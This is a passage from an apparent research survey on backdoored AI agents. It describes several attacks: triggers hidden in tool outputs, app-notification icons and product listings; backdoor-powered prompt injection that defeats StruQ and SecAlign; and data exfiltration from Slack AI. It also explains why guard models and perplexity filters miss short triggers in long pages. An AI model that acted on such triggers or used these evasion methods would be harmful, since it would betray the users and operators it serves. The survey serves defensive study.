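A trigger in an observation stays in the context, so it can also have a delayed effect. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) study how attacks spread through an agent's work in this way. They divide the work into planning, memory retrieval and tool use, insert an attack into the output of one stage, and record everything the agent does afterwards. For agents built on GPT models, they report that triggers persisted in 60.28% of tool-stage attacks, compared with 43.58% of planning attacks and 77.97% of memory attacks.

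The "persistence" figure is an average attack success rate, not a count of the steps through which a trigger survives. It is the share of trials in which the agent did what the attacker had specified, however many steps that took. A trigger that stayed in the context for 20 steps without changing the agent's behaviour would count as a failure.

The average covers two models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, on three tasks: answering questions, writing code and making driving decisions. It also combines two attacks with very different success rates. Separate averages calculated from Feng and colleagues' figures are about 88% for AdvAgent and about 33% for DemonAgent. On the coding task, DemonAgent succeeded in only about 4% of trials.

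The average excludes a fourth task, in which the agent shops on web pages. GPT-4o mini was the only GPT model tested on it, and the two tool-stage attacks succeeded in 2.5% and 4.5% of trials. These results are more relevant than the 60.28% to operators whose agents browse the web, although they come from a single model. The figure also varies between model families, from 23% for Claude to 54% for Qwen.

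More importantly, the GPT figure measures a run-time attack, in which Feng and colleagues alter what one of the agent's components returns. It doesn't measure a backdoor in the weights of the GPT models, which are closed. Their experiment shows that harmful content from a tool can often control an agent's later behaviour. This is closer to indirect prompt injection than to the trained response that Syros and colleagues measured.

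### Triggers in screenshots

Some agents operate a phone or computer by looking at screenshots. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRAE*, trained backdoors into phone agents of this kind, using the icon of an ordinary app as the trigger. The icon appears on the screen when a notification arrives, such as a friend request on a messaging app. The attacker can therefore activate the backdoor by sending a message, without access to the phone.

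Luo and colleagues associated different icons with different actions, such as clicking, typing or returning to the home screen, so a series of notifications from different apps could make the agent perform a series of actions. They report success rates above 90% across ten phone operations, and above 87% when the screen resolution varied. Reaching 90% took about 2,000 training samples per trigger, whereas 100 were enough for the text trigger in τ-Bench. Luo and colleagues first had to train the model to tell the icons apart, because icons are small and look alike, and the rest of the screen dominates what the model sees.

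The notification also has to be on the screen when the agent takes a screenshot. According to Luo and colleagues, agents take one every 2 to 3 seconds and notifications last 2 to 5 seconds. If the agent takes a screenshot every 3 seconds, a 2-second notification that arrives at a random moment has a two-thirds chance of appearing in one. A notification that lasts 3 seconds or longer will appear in at least one.

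A text filter can't find such a trigger. Even if the operator's software extracted and checked every word in the screenshot, it would find only the text of a normal notification, because the trigger is the picture beside it. Conversely, an agent that works only from screenshots wouldn't see Boisvert and colleagues' hidden page elements, which never appear on the screen. Which triggers can reach an agent therefore depends on how it reads its environment, and a filter has to inspect content in the same form that the model receives.

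Luo and colleagues describe related earlier attacks in which a deceptive pop-up window lures an agent into clicking on it. The pop-up has to attract the agent's attention and mislead it, whereas a notification icon needs no persuasive content. Pop-ups are also easier to use against web agents than against phone agents, because phone operating systems don't let an outsider add elements to another app's screen.

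### How far the results reach

The models with trained text backdoors in these studies all have open weights and are small by current standards, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. There is no sign in the τ-Bench results that size protects a model within that range. The studies provide no direct evidence about larger or closed models, because those in Feng and colleagues' GPT experiments had no backdoor trained into them.

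Some of the studies use high poison rates, but how much this matters depends on the attacker. Syros and colleagues add a matching clean example for every poisoned one, so their rates of 25% and 50% correspond to a sixth and a quarter of the final training data. Nobody could slip that much into a dataset that a careful developer collects from many sources. An attacker who trains and publishes the model, as in their scenario, chooses all of the data and can use any rate. The low thresholds that Boisvert and colleagues found are the relevant evidence for an attacker who contributes only a few traces to someone else's collection, but they come from tests in familiar environments. None of these experiments tests a small amount of poison in unfamiliar environments, and the sharp fall at Syros and colleagues' lower rate suggests that this would be considerably harder for the attacker.

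The researchers also made sure that the agent would meet the trigger. Yang and colleagues kept only requests whose search results contained Adidas products, Boisvert and colleagues inserted the trigger during the evaluation, and Syros and colleagues chose tasks that would lead the agent to it. In their runs the keyword reached the agent between 90 and 99 times out of 100, and they left the other runs out of the success rate. What they measured is the probability of the payload once the trigger is in the context. If false triggers are negligible, the probability that a given task ends in the payload is

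$$P(\text{payload}) = P(\text{trigger in context}) \times P(\text{payload} \mid \text{trigger in context}).$$

If a trigger turns up in one task out of 1,000 and the attack succeeds 90% of the time when it does, the payload would follow in about 9 tasks out of 10,000. The experiments give good estimates of the success rate for particular models but almost no information about how often a trigger turns up, which depends on where an attacker can put it.

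The results also don't measure how many agents in use contain a backdoor. Syros and colleagues ran their compromised agents in sandboxes, isolated environments where they could do no harm, and did not publish the models. Boisvert and colleagues used synthetic environments without real user data. Their success rates are evidence of what a backdoored agent can do when it encounters its trigger, but they don't show that such attacks have taken place.

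## When the trigger's author is neither the user nor the operator

How often an agent encounters a trigger depends on who can give it text to read. Four roles matter. The poisoner trains the backdoor into the model, and the placer puts the trigger in something the agent will read. The user requests the task, and the operator builds and runs the application the agent runs in. One person can fill several of these roles, and some attacks have no placer.

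In older attacks on chat models, the poisoner was usually also the placer and the user. Yang and colleagues point out that only the attacker knew the trigger, so the attacker typed it, mainly to harm whoever had deployed the model. In jailbreaks, which are messages written to get forbidden output from a model, the user is also the attacker. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a jailbreak as a contest between two parties, a trusted model provider and an untrusted user. It counts three parties in a prompt injection: a trusted provider, a trusted application developer and an untrusted source of data. With a backdoor, the operator can't trust the model provider either, because the provider is the poisoner or has been deceived by the poisoner.

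### Who puts the trigger in place

A poisoner who has published a backdoored coding model can post the trigger in a public repository. If the model is for shopping, the poisoner can open a seller's account and put the trigger in a product listing. Neither step requires contact with the operator or the user. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker in this position in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*. The attacker is an ordinary member of a shopping or social site, without administrator rights, who uploads a manipulated product photo that then appears in the screenshots that other people's agents take.

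The attacker in their study has little control over how the photo appears. In two searches for "Apple" on the Chinese shopping site JD.com, the same image appeared in different positions with different products around it. Images that earlier methods had optimised for a nearly fixed layout almost never worked when the layout varied this way. The models had no backdoor, so the attacker had to adjust the image against a copy of the model until the copy produced the desired action. A poisoner can avoid this work by training the model in advance to respond to a chosen trigger.

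Someone other than the poisoner can also place the trigger in a web page or tool output. The poisoner might sell the trigger, or another attacker might recover it from the model. A person might also copy it unknowingly, for instance by reusing a file from someone else's repository.

The backdoor determines what a separate placer can do with the trigger. Syros and colleagues trained fixed payloads into their coding agents, so a placer could set off those payloads but not change them. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025; not the group that built StruQ) trained three models to carry out whatever instruction appears between two copies of the trigger. The poisoned training examples contained only harmless instructions, but in a test with 160 new instructions and no defence, the models obeyed 98% to 100% of the time. Anyone who learned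 the trigger could therefore write their own payload. The poisoner might be a hired data labeller who slipped some examples into a training set and never saw the finished model.

In Yang and colleagues' "Adidas" attack, nobody plants the trigger in the search results. The shop lists Adidas shoes because it sells them, and the search returns them because the user asked for sneakers. Nobody does anything wrong after the training. Yang and colleagues also tried a broader version in which the user's request could mention shirts, boots or other clothing. The poisoner can't control when such a backdoor activates or whom it affects, but this hardly matters if the aim is to sell more of one brand. The operator also has no suspicious listing to take down, and removing the trigger from the search results would hide a major brand from customers.

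### What prompt-side defences expect of the sender

When a service detects a suspicious message, it can refuse the request, rate-limit or ban the account, or ask the sender to rephrase. These measures all act on the sender, which is reasonable if the sender wrote the suspicious text. The sender can be the attacker in a backdoor attack too, since Chen and colleagues also consider a user who types the trigger to extract a secret from the system prompt. But if the trigger comes from a web page, these measures act on the victim.

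Even if an operator's observation filter found every trigger, refusing the request each time, as the operator would for a suspicious prompt, would stop the user's task along with the payload. Whoever placed the trigger would lose only one victim. Refusal would also let anyone who knows the trigger disrupt the service by posting it on a popular page, since every protected agent that read the page would stop work. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), a later project from the StruQ group, excludes defences that detect an attack and refuse to respond, and requires the model to answer the legitimate instruction even while under attack.

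Rate limits help against someone who sends many variations of a jailbreak from one account, but a placer only has to post the trigger once. If 1,000 people each ask their agent a single question that leads to the page, the placer gets 1,000 chances without any account exceeding a limit. A poisoner who has published the model's weights can also test the backdoor on a private copy, without using the operator's service.

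Banning the user's account would remove an innocent customer and leave the trigger in place. The person who planted the trigger may have no account with the operator. The shop or code host that carries the text could ban that person, so the operator's best option is to report the page and wait for the other company to act. Reporting works only if that company recognises a harmless-looking string as an attack, and when the trigger is an ordinary word such as "Adidas", there is nobody to report.

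Asking the user to rephrase fails for the same reason as a paraphrasing defence, because the trigger isn't in the user's words.

Judging whether the sender means harm does not help either, because the user's intentions are good and the planted text may look innocent too. *StruQ* gives the example of an application that scores job candidates from 1 to 10. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to print 10, a number that no general safety filter would flag.

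Operators can instead check what the agent is about to do. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check for actions that would send information from the conversation to a third party. The system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action and tells the agent to find another way. The check is meant to protect the user, whoever wrote the text that misled the agent. It should help against backdoors that leak data. It wouldn't stop the agent from buying an unsuitable pair of Adidas shoes, because the user asked for shoes and the shop receives only normal order details.

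### Trusted sites carry strangers' text

An operator that can't identify who placed a trigger might at least restrict the agent to reputable websites. OpenAI's guidance for its Atlas browser, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in October 2025, similarly recommended using an agent with access to the user's accounts only for well-defined actions on "very trusted sites".

A list of trusted sites reduces the risk by keeping the agent away from sites that attackers set up themselves, which prevents attacks that depend on controlling a whole page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains two weaknesses of such lists. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link that begins at a trusted address can end at an attacker's site. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, which can teach people to click through them without thinking.

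Even an agent that never leaves a trusted site can read content that the site's owner didn't write. On a shopping site, thousands of sellers write the listings and customers write the reviews. A code host stores files from anyone who opens an account. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker uploads a photo to the kind of site that an operator would put on a list of trusted sites.

Private workplace tools have the same weakness. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues describe an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Slack AI, an assistant that searches a company's chat messages. The attacker belonged to the workspace but couldn't read a private channel. They created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction in it. When a colleague later asked the assistant for a secret from the private channel, the search also returned the attacker's post, and the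 assistant produced a link with the secret encoded in it. Clicking the link would send the secret to the attacker. This prompt injection needed no backdoor, but a trigger could arrive by the same route.

OpenAI's system loads an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address in public. OpenAI chose this check over judging sites by reputation. An address that contains someone's private data will almost never pass. OpenAI says explicitly that the check doesn't show that a page's content is trustworthy. A public product page with a trigger in its description would pass.

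### Ranking text by its source

The operator usually can't tell who wrote a piece of text, but the harness tracks how it arrived. The harness can therefore mark tool outputs as less authoritative than the user's request, and developers can train the model to treat them that way.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares the model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, whoever wrote it. It proposes ranking instructions by source and training the model to follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. OpenAI used this scheme in GPT-4o mini and has continued to develop it. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) ranks system instructions highest, followed by developer, user and tool instructions. Its training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. These benchmarks test whether a model handles conflicting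 instructions correctly, not whether it contains a backdoor.

StruQ has only two ranks, prompt and data. A front-end program puts reserved marker tokens between the two parts and deletes any imitations of those markers from the data. The model then trains on examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct response ignores it. If $x$ is such an input and $y_w$ the response to the legitimate instruction, training minimises

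$$-\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

In the original tests, StruQ reduced the success rate of every handwritten injection to below 2%. But GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of tokens, still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model.

SecAlign adds the response that the model should avoid, $y_l$, which obeys the injected instruction. Let $m_\theta = \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ be the margin by which the model favours the good response over the bad one. SecAlign minimises

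$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_0)\big),$$

where $m_0$ is the margin before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the margin grows. SecAlign reduced the success of handwritten injections to 0% and kept most of the optimised ones below 10%.

An attacker who adapts to either defence can get past it. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents injections that break such fine-tuned defences by exploiting the model's architecture. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which adaptive attacks bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A backdoor can get past the defences with a trigger of a few characters, without the careful optimisation those attacks need.

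### What a trigger does to the ranking

Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 examples, of which 2% were poisoned, and then applied StruQ or SecAlign with about 20,000 more. The same order would occur if a developer unknowingly used a poisoned dataset and hardened the model later. The trigger was a short greeting in square brackets on either side of an instruction.

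In the phishing task, each model answered 500 questions using a retrieved document to which the attacker had added an instruction to output a phishing address. The table compares the backdoored injection with the most successful of five ordinary ones.

| Model | Defence | Best ordinary injection | Backdoored injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | None | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | StruQ | 25.2% | 100% |
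| Qwen2-7B | SecAlign | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 71.2% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 7.0% | 96.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 100% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | StruQ | 39.4% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | SecAlign | 0.0% | 98.2% |

Comparing the backdoored attack with the simplest ordinary injection, which only adds the instruction to the document, shows what the trigger contributes. With the SecAlign defence on Qwen2-7B, the ordinary injection worked in 2 of 500 trials. When the trigger surrounded the instruction, the attack worked in 489. Against three other defences, which only add reminders to the prompt or repeat the user's instruction, the backdoored attack succeeded 100% of the time on all three models.

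The results varied more in the other tasks. When the injected instruction asked for an advertisement, SecAlign reduced the backdoored attack's success rate to 50% on Mistral-7B but left it at 100% on the other two models. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of SecAlign's training examples resembled requests for advertisements, and that something particular to Mistral also contributed to the drop.

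Another task was to make the model reveal a password that its system prompt told it to protect. With SecAlign, the backdoored attack succeeded 59% to 63% of the time. On Mistral-7B, however, ordinary injections already succeeded in 51% to 56% of these trials, so SecAlign was hardly working and the trigger added fairly little. The claim that backdoors "nullify" the defences is well supported for phishing but too strong for this case.

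Chen and colleagues also repeated the phishing test on Qwen2-7B with less poisoned data. With 500 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the training data, the attack was about as effective as before. With 100 examples, or 0.1%, it succeeded about 70% of the time without a defence and about 7% of the time with StruQ. So training a model to rank its sources can suppress a weakly learned backdoor, although the evidence comes from one model, one task and one of the two defences.

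Chen and colleagues also tried to repair the weights with fine-mixing, which replaces some of the model's parameters with those of the clean pre-trained version and then trains the mixture on clean data. Fine-mixing removed the phishing attack from Llama3-8B entirely, but that model still followed 50% of the triggered advertising instructions. On the other two models, the advertising attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

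These models answered questions about a document and didn't run as agents. The attack was also easy to notice, because the backdoored models almost never answered the user's question. A user who asked about Warsaw and received only a web address would know that something was wrong. Syros and colleagues' agents, which finished the task and made one extra tool call, would be much harder to catch.

### Why the trained rule gives way

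In an operating system, code outside the program enforces the privilege rule, and the program can't change it. A language model instead learns how to rank its sources by authority. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that models learn some of this ranking even from training data not designed to teach it, because the assistant in ordinary chat logs nearly always obeys the system prompt. It also cites attacks that used forged role markers to make a tool's output appear to have higher authority. A model can learn to respond to a trigger in the same way it learned to respond to those markers.

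After both rounds of training, a backdoored model tends to ignore instructions in the data section, but it also tends to follow any instruction with the trigger around it. These tendencies conflict when a triggered instruction appears in the data section. The model's output then depends on which tendency is stronger in that context, because nothing outside the model enforces the ranking.

The defender's training does little to weaken the second habit. Both losses above are averages over the defender's own examples, none of which contains the trigger, because the defender doesn't know it. The model can therefore reach a very low loss by learning to ignore ordinary injections, without changing its response to the trigger. The training can still affect the backdoor indirectly, since all behaviours share the same weights. This would explain why StruQ suppressed a backdoor that the model had learned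 from only 100 examples. It also fits the suggestion that SecAlign did better on advertisements because its examples resembled them. This account remains an inference, because Chen and colleagues measured only the models' behaviour.

Boisvert and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents. After they trained backdoored models further on thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate stayed above 90% in τ-Bench and at 100% in WebArena. They also gave the τ-Bench agent three rounds of reinforcement learning on tasks without the trigger, rewarding it only for completing the task. Its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. An agent that leaks data and still finishes its task would earn the full reward, and without the trigger there was no leak to penalise.

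A defender who knew the trigger could add triggered examples to the training set, with the legitimate response marked as correct. This would probably work, as the repair based on UNMASK did, but the defender would first have to find the trigger.

StruQ and SecAlign assume that the model is trustworthy and that an attacker can change only the data at run time. A poisoner violates the first assumption, so none of this means that the two defenses fail at what they were built to do. Chu (2026) argues more generally, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another.

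Chen and colleagues' experiment favoured the defences in one respect, because the trigger came with an explicit instruction that a well-trained model could have ignored. The keyword in Syros and colleagues' repositories and the brand name in Yang and colleagues' shop contain no instruction, so a defence that ranks instructions has nothing to demote. The agent also can't ignore the shop's list of shoes without failing the task. Developers even train models not to ignore tool data of this kind. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level ranking with tool outputs near the bottom. Of the training examples where the tool output wasn't the source of the conflict, 70% included harmless tool data, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat its presence as a sign of attack.

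## Why long and noisy content hides a short trigger

Prompt detectors can also check tool outputs if developers run them there, but they then have to find a trigger of a few tokens in a web page or file. This gets harder as the text gets longer.

### Averaging over a whole page

Perplexity shows the problem most simply. Suppose that ordinary tokens each have a surprisal of 3 nats and that a trigger consists of five tokens at 10 nats each. A nat is the unit of surprisal when the logarithm is natural, and equals about 1.44 bits. These values are illustrative. They correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 20 for an ordinary token and 1 in 22,000 for a trigger token. For a text with $n$ ordinary tokens and $m$ trigger tokens,

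$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(3 + \frac{7m}{n+m}\right).$$

In a request with 30 ordinary tokens, the trigger raises the average surprisal from 3 to 4 nats and the perplexity from about 20 to 55. In a page with 8,000 ordinary tokens, the same trigger raises the average only to 3.004 nats and the perplexity by about 0.4%, an effect called dilution.

A 0.4% rise in perplexity is hard to detect because clean pages differ from one another by more than that. Suppose that pages differ only by chance and that the surprisals of single tokens are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 nats. The average over 8,000 tokens then has a standard deviation of 0.034 nats, nearly eight times what the trigger adds. In the 30-token request, the standard deviation is 0.55 nats and the trigger adds 1 nat. Real pages differ by much more than chance, since a news article and a table of part numbers have quite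 different average surprisals.

### How long observations are

Web pages can be much longer than 8,000 tokens. *Weasel* (2026), a paper on selecting training data for web agents, reports that a single page in the AgentTrek dataset can reach 180,000 tokens as an accessibility tree. Much of that length comes from headers, sidebars and duplicated menus, and only a small part of the tree matters for the next action. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) rules out raw HTML because it uses far more tokens than an accessibility tree or a screenshot.

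*FocusAgent* (2025) describes a way to shorten these observations. A language model picks out the lines of the tree that the current step needs, and the agent reads only those. In three examples in the paper, from the benchmarks WorkArena and WebArena, this removed 96% to 99% of the tree. These are selected examples, not averages, but they suggest that an agent may need very little of a page.

Pruning could also remove a trigger that sits in an irrelevant part of the page, but it wouldn't remove "Adidas" from a list of shoes, because the agent needs the list. The model that does the pruning has to read the whole page, so it must not contain the same backdoor.

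### Scoring short windows

The natural fix for dilution is to divide the page into short windows, score each one separately and flag the page if any score exceeds a threshold. In a window of 10 tokens, the five trigger tokens from the example raise the average to 6.5 nats and the perplexity to about 665. A window boundary may split the trigger, but overlapping windows largely solve that problem.

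The cost is that one page now involves hundreds of tests. An 8,000-token page has 800 windows of 10 tokens. If each clean window has a probability $p$ of a false alarm and the windows are independent, the probability that a clean page raises at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^{800}.$$

At $p = 0.1\%$, about 55% of clean pages are flagged. To flag only 1% of them, the operator needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.00126% per window, or one in 80,000 windows. This requires a much higher threshold, and some triggers will fall below it. ONION has the same problem, with even more tests per page because it scores one word at a time.

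Real windows aren't independent, because a page with one line of odd identifiers often has many. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per window, clean pages still average 0.8 false alarms, but the alarms cluster on fewer pages. If they all fell on the 10% of pages that contain code, the filter would flag about 10% of pages instead of 55%. But it would flag nearly every page with code, so it would be useless to a coding agent.

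An operator can avoid the independence assumption by recording the highest window score on each of several hundred clean pages and setting the threshold from those scores. The resulting false positive rate holds only for pages like the ones in the sample. Calibration can fail badly, as Boisvert and colleagues found with a different kind of detector, which compares a model's internal activity with its normal range. They calibrated it on 10,000 traces from the WebArena environment, and it then flagged every clean WebArena sample in the test.

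Windowed perplexity has worked on shorter texts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested it on emails that Google's Gemini model had retrieved. Windows of 20 tokens worked best, catching 81% of attacks with no false positives and 90.5% at a 1% false positive rate. These attacks came from an automated search that produces runs of unreadable tokens. Perplexity filtering caught none of the attacks from two other methods, which write readable text.

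Two differences make this result less encouraging for short triggers in web pages. Five trigger tokens fill only a quarter of the window that a run of 20 unreadable tokens would fill, so with the illustrative surprisals, the window's perplexity would be about 116 instead of 22,000. The 1% false positive rate is also per email, and it would grow to about 33% for a page with 40 times as many windows as a typical email if the windows were independent. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause many false positives.

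### What guard models read of a long text

Many guard models can't process a whole web page at once. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, lists the input limits of 14 detectors. Ten accept 512 tokens, one accepts 1,024 and three accept 2,048. The researchers ran each detector as its documentation describes, which for ten of the 14 meant cutting off everything beyond the limit. A trigger in the text that was cut off never reaches the detector, just as it never reaches a filter on the user's prompt.

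The other four detectors split long text into pieces and take the highest score. Three are versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, which use segments of 512 tokens. The fourth, Sheltron, uses windows of 1,024 tokens that start 768 tokens apart. Neighbouring windows therefore share 256 tokens, so a short trigger always appears whole in at least one of them.

Truncation can also break a detector's input format. The documented setup for a detector called Prismor cuts the entire formatted prompt at 512 tokens, which on long inputs removes the marker that prompts the model to begin its answer. The researchers kept the format intact by shortening only the text being checked, but an operator who followed the documentation would get a malformed prompt for every long page.

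The table shows how a 512-token limit affects texts of different lengths. The last column assumes that each segment has a 1% false positive rate and that segments are independent.

| Length of the text | Share read if the detector truncates | Segments if it splits | Chance of a false alarm if it splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 100% | 1 | 1% |
| 2,000 tokens | 26% | 4 | 4% |
| 8,000 tokens | 6.4% | 16 | 15% |
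| 30,000 tokens | 1.7% | 59 | 45% |
| 180,000 tokens | 0.3% | 352 | 97% |

Longer segments require fewer tests but bring back some of the dilution. Five trigger tokens make up about 1% of a 512-token segment and would raise its perplexity by about 7% in the illustrative example. This figure doesn't predict how well these guard models would perform, because they are classifiers and don't compute perplexity. Only experiments can show whether dilution affects them too.

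### Measured losses as the text grows

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and asked 13 guard models whether the whole text was safe. On average, the models detected 76% of the harmful passages when the text was 256 words long and 25% when it was 32,768 words long.

To test whether length alone makes a text harder to judge, Chen and colleagues also filled the same lengths with repeated copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Dilution therefore seems to cause most of the loss, although the repeated copies also gave the models many more chances to notice the harm.

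A further experiment supports this explanation. On texts of roughly 8,000 to 32,000 words, six of the guard models detected 47.8% of the harmful passages. When Chen and colleagues let the models attend only to the harmful passage, the rate rose to 70.2%. When they let the models attend only to an equally short piece of the harmless text, the rate fell to 24%, so shortening the input helped only if the harmful part remained.

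Models also detected the passage more often at the beginning or end of a text than in the middle. In a smaller test with source code as the surrounding text, which is closer to what a coding agent reads, detection fell from 84% to 49%. On Wikipedia texts, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's detection rate fell from 84% in the shortest to 69% in the longest, while WildGuard-7B's fell from 86% to almost zero.

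The experiment shows that these models can miss even the content they were trained to recognise. It doesn't measure trigger detection, because the passages were harmful in meaning and many were a hundred words or longer. A backdoor trigger can be much shorter and needn't mean anything harmful.

Splitting the text recovered much of the loss. Chen and colleagues divided long inputs into chunks of 64 to 512 words, depending on the input's length, and flagged the whole input if the model flagged any chunk. Across the six guard models, the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 65 to 82, but the false positive rate also rose, from 16.9% to 29.4%.

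That increase is smaller than the independence calculation might suggest, but the test conditions favoured a small increase. Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues removed every piece of Wikipedia text that any of a set of guard models flagged as unsafe. This kept harmful content out of the text meant to be harmless, but it also removed passages likely to cause false alarms. Nobody filters an agent's web pages this way, so the increase would probably be larger in practice.

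Prompt injection detectors have similar trouble with long documents. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on research papers, CVs, code changes and email threads of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Two detectors flagged every clean document, and two others missed every attack. Prompt Guard 2 missed at most 5% of attacks but flagged 41% to 95% of clean documents, depending on the document type. The original Prompt Guard flagged at most 4% of clean documents but missed 37% to 98% of attacks. Liu and colleagues report that splitting the documents into segments didn't resolve this trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

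These tests don't isolate the effect of length, because the documents and attacks also differ from those in earlier benchmarks. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) compared lengths more directly in *MINE*. They took 694 questions with short source texts and expanded each text to about 4,000 words on the same topic, keeping the sentence with the answer. They then injected instructions into both the short and long versions.

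Some defences, but not all, became much weaker on the long texts. With Llama-3.1-70B, a filter that looks for outlying passages let 52% of attacks succeed on the short texts and 81% on the long ones. With a reminder to ignore instructions in the data, the attack success rate rose from 43% to 81%. But with another model, the same filter did slightly better on the long texts. A defence that repeats the user's question after the text also did slightly better on them with all three models tested.

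A trained detector that removes injected instructions kept the attack success rate at 0% on both short and long texts, which is the clearest evidence that detection can work on long text. However, it had learned from labelled injections, and a defender has no such examples of a secret trigger. It also often removed the answer along with the attack. When the injection was disguised as a natural change of topic, Llama-3.1-70B answered only 4% of questions correctly on the short texts and 20% on the long ones.

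Phan and colleagues' own method keeps the passages most closely related to the user's question and to each other and discards the rest, without looking for attacks. On the long texts, it held the average attack success rate to 1.6% or less for each model. When the attacker knew the method and wrote injections on the document's topic, the rate was 4.8% on short texts and 23.2% on long ones. A trigger of a few tokens inside a relevant passage would probably survive, because the method keeps or drops whole passages.

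### What an alarm is worth

Even a detector with good error rates produces mostly false alarms if triggers are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of pages with a trigger, $r$ the detector's recall (the share of triggered pages it flags) and $f$ its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose that one page in 100,000 carries a trigger, and that a detector catches 90% of those pages but also wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. Among 10 million pages, 100 have a trigger and the detector finds 90 of them, but it also flags about 100,000 clean pages. Only about one in 1,100 of its alarms is correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.0009% of clean pages.

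The figure of one in 100,000 is an assumption, since the experiments with backdoored agents don't show how often triggers turn up. If the agent's model has no backdoor, triggers have no effect and every alarm is false in practice.

An agent that reads 40 pages per task would raise at least one false alarm in about 33% of tasks, again assuming independent errors. Stopping the task at each alarm would interrupt far too many tasks. Over 100,000 pages, or 2,500 tasks, the operator would stop more than 800 to prevent about one activation. Asking the user each time would be little better, since the user can't tell whether an odd string is a trigger.

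A second, slower detector could check only the flagged pages. If it also had 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 7% of the remaining alarms would be correct. There might then be few enough alarms for people to review. But two detectors that both react to unusual strings will tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

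The agent could also delete the flagged window and continue. This does little harm if the window is part of a menu, but it could remove an order number or a line of code that the task needs. Or the harness could leave the page alone and require confirmation for outgoing requests during the rest of the task. This would slow a third of tasks somewhat, but none would fail because of a false alarm alone. A filter with low precision is still useful, but only with responses that do little harm when the alarm is wrong.

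### Whether length also hides the trigger from the model

Long text that hides a trigger from a filter might also hide it from the backdoored model. The attacker would then gain nothing by placing the trigger in a long page.

The model, however, is better placed than the filter to detect the trigger, because it has been trained to respond to it. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples reinforces any internal change that links the trigger to the payload, no matter how much other text surrounds the trigger. The filter isn't trained this way because the defender doesn't know the trigger.

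The two searches also differ in how often they produce false matches. In the illustrative example, the trigger's five tokens have a total surprisal of 50 nats, so the chance of this exact string appearing at a given position is $e^{-50}$. Over 8,000 positions, the chance of an accidental match is about 1 in $10^{18}$. A model that responds to one particular string can therefore be very sensitive to it without false activations. A filter that looks for any unusual string is prone to false alarms, since a long page has many such strings. Real backdoors also respond to partial matches, which makes accidental activation more likely, but a defender who knew the trigger could still find it with an ordinary text search on a page of any length.

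The experimental results fit this account. With 5% of the WebArena data poisoned, Boisvert and colleagues' 100-token trigger worked in 98.2% of tasks, and a 500-token version worked in 90.9%. With 25% poisoned, both worked almost every time. If the trigger's share of the page were decisive, the longer trigger should have done better.

But the objection has some merit. The guard models in Chen and colleagues' tests had also been trained to recognise their target, and they still missed most of it in long texts. Chen and colleagues note that developers train such models almost entirely on short texts. A backdoor learned from short observations might weaken in the same way when the agent reads long ones. This could partly explain why Syros and colleagues' weaker backdoor usually failed in the cli-spinners repository, although their experiment doesn't test this.

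Boisvert and colleagues varied the trigger's length but not the page's, so their results don't show how quickly a backdoor weakens as the surrounding text grows. An attacker can measure this on a private copy of the model and train on longer pages if necessary. Without knowing the trigger, a defender can't measure the filter's recall for it on pages of any length.

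## Why perplexity filters cannot separate triggers from markup

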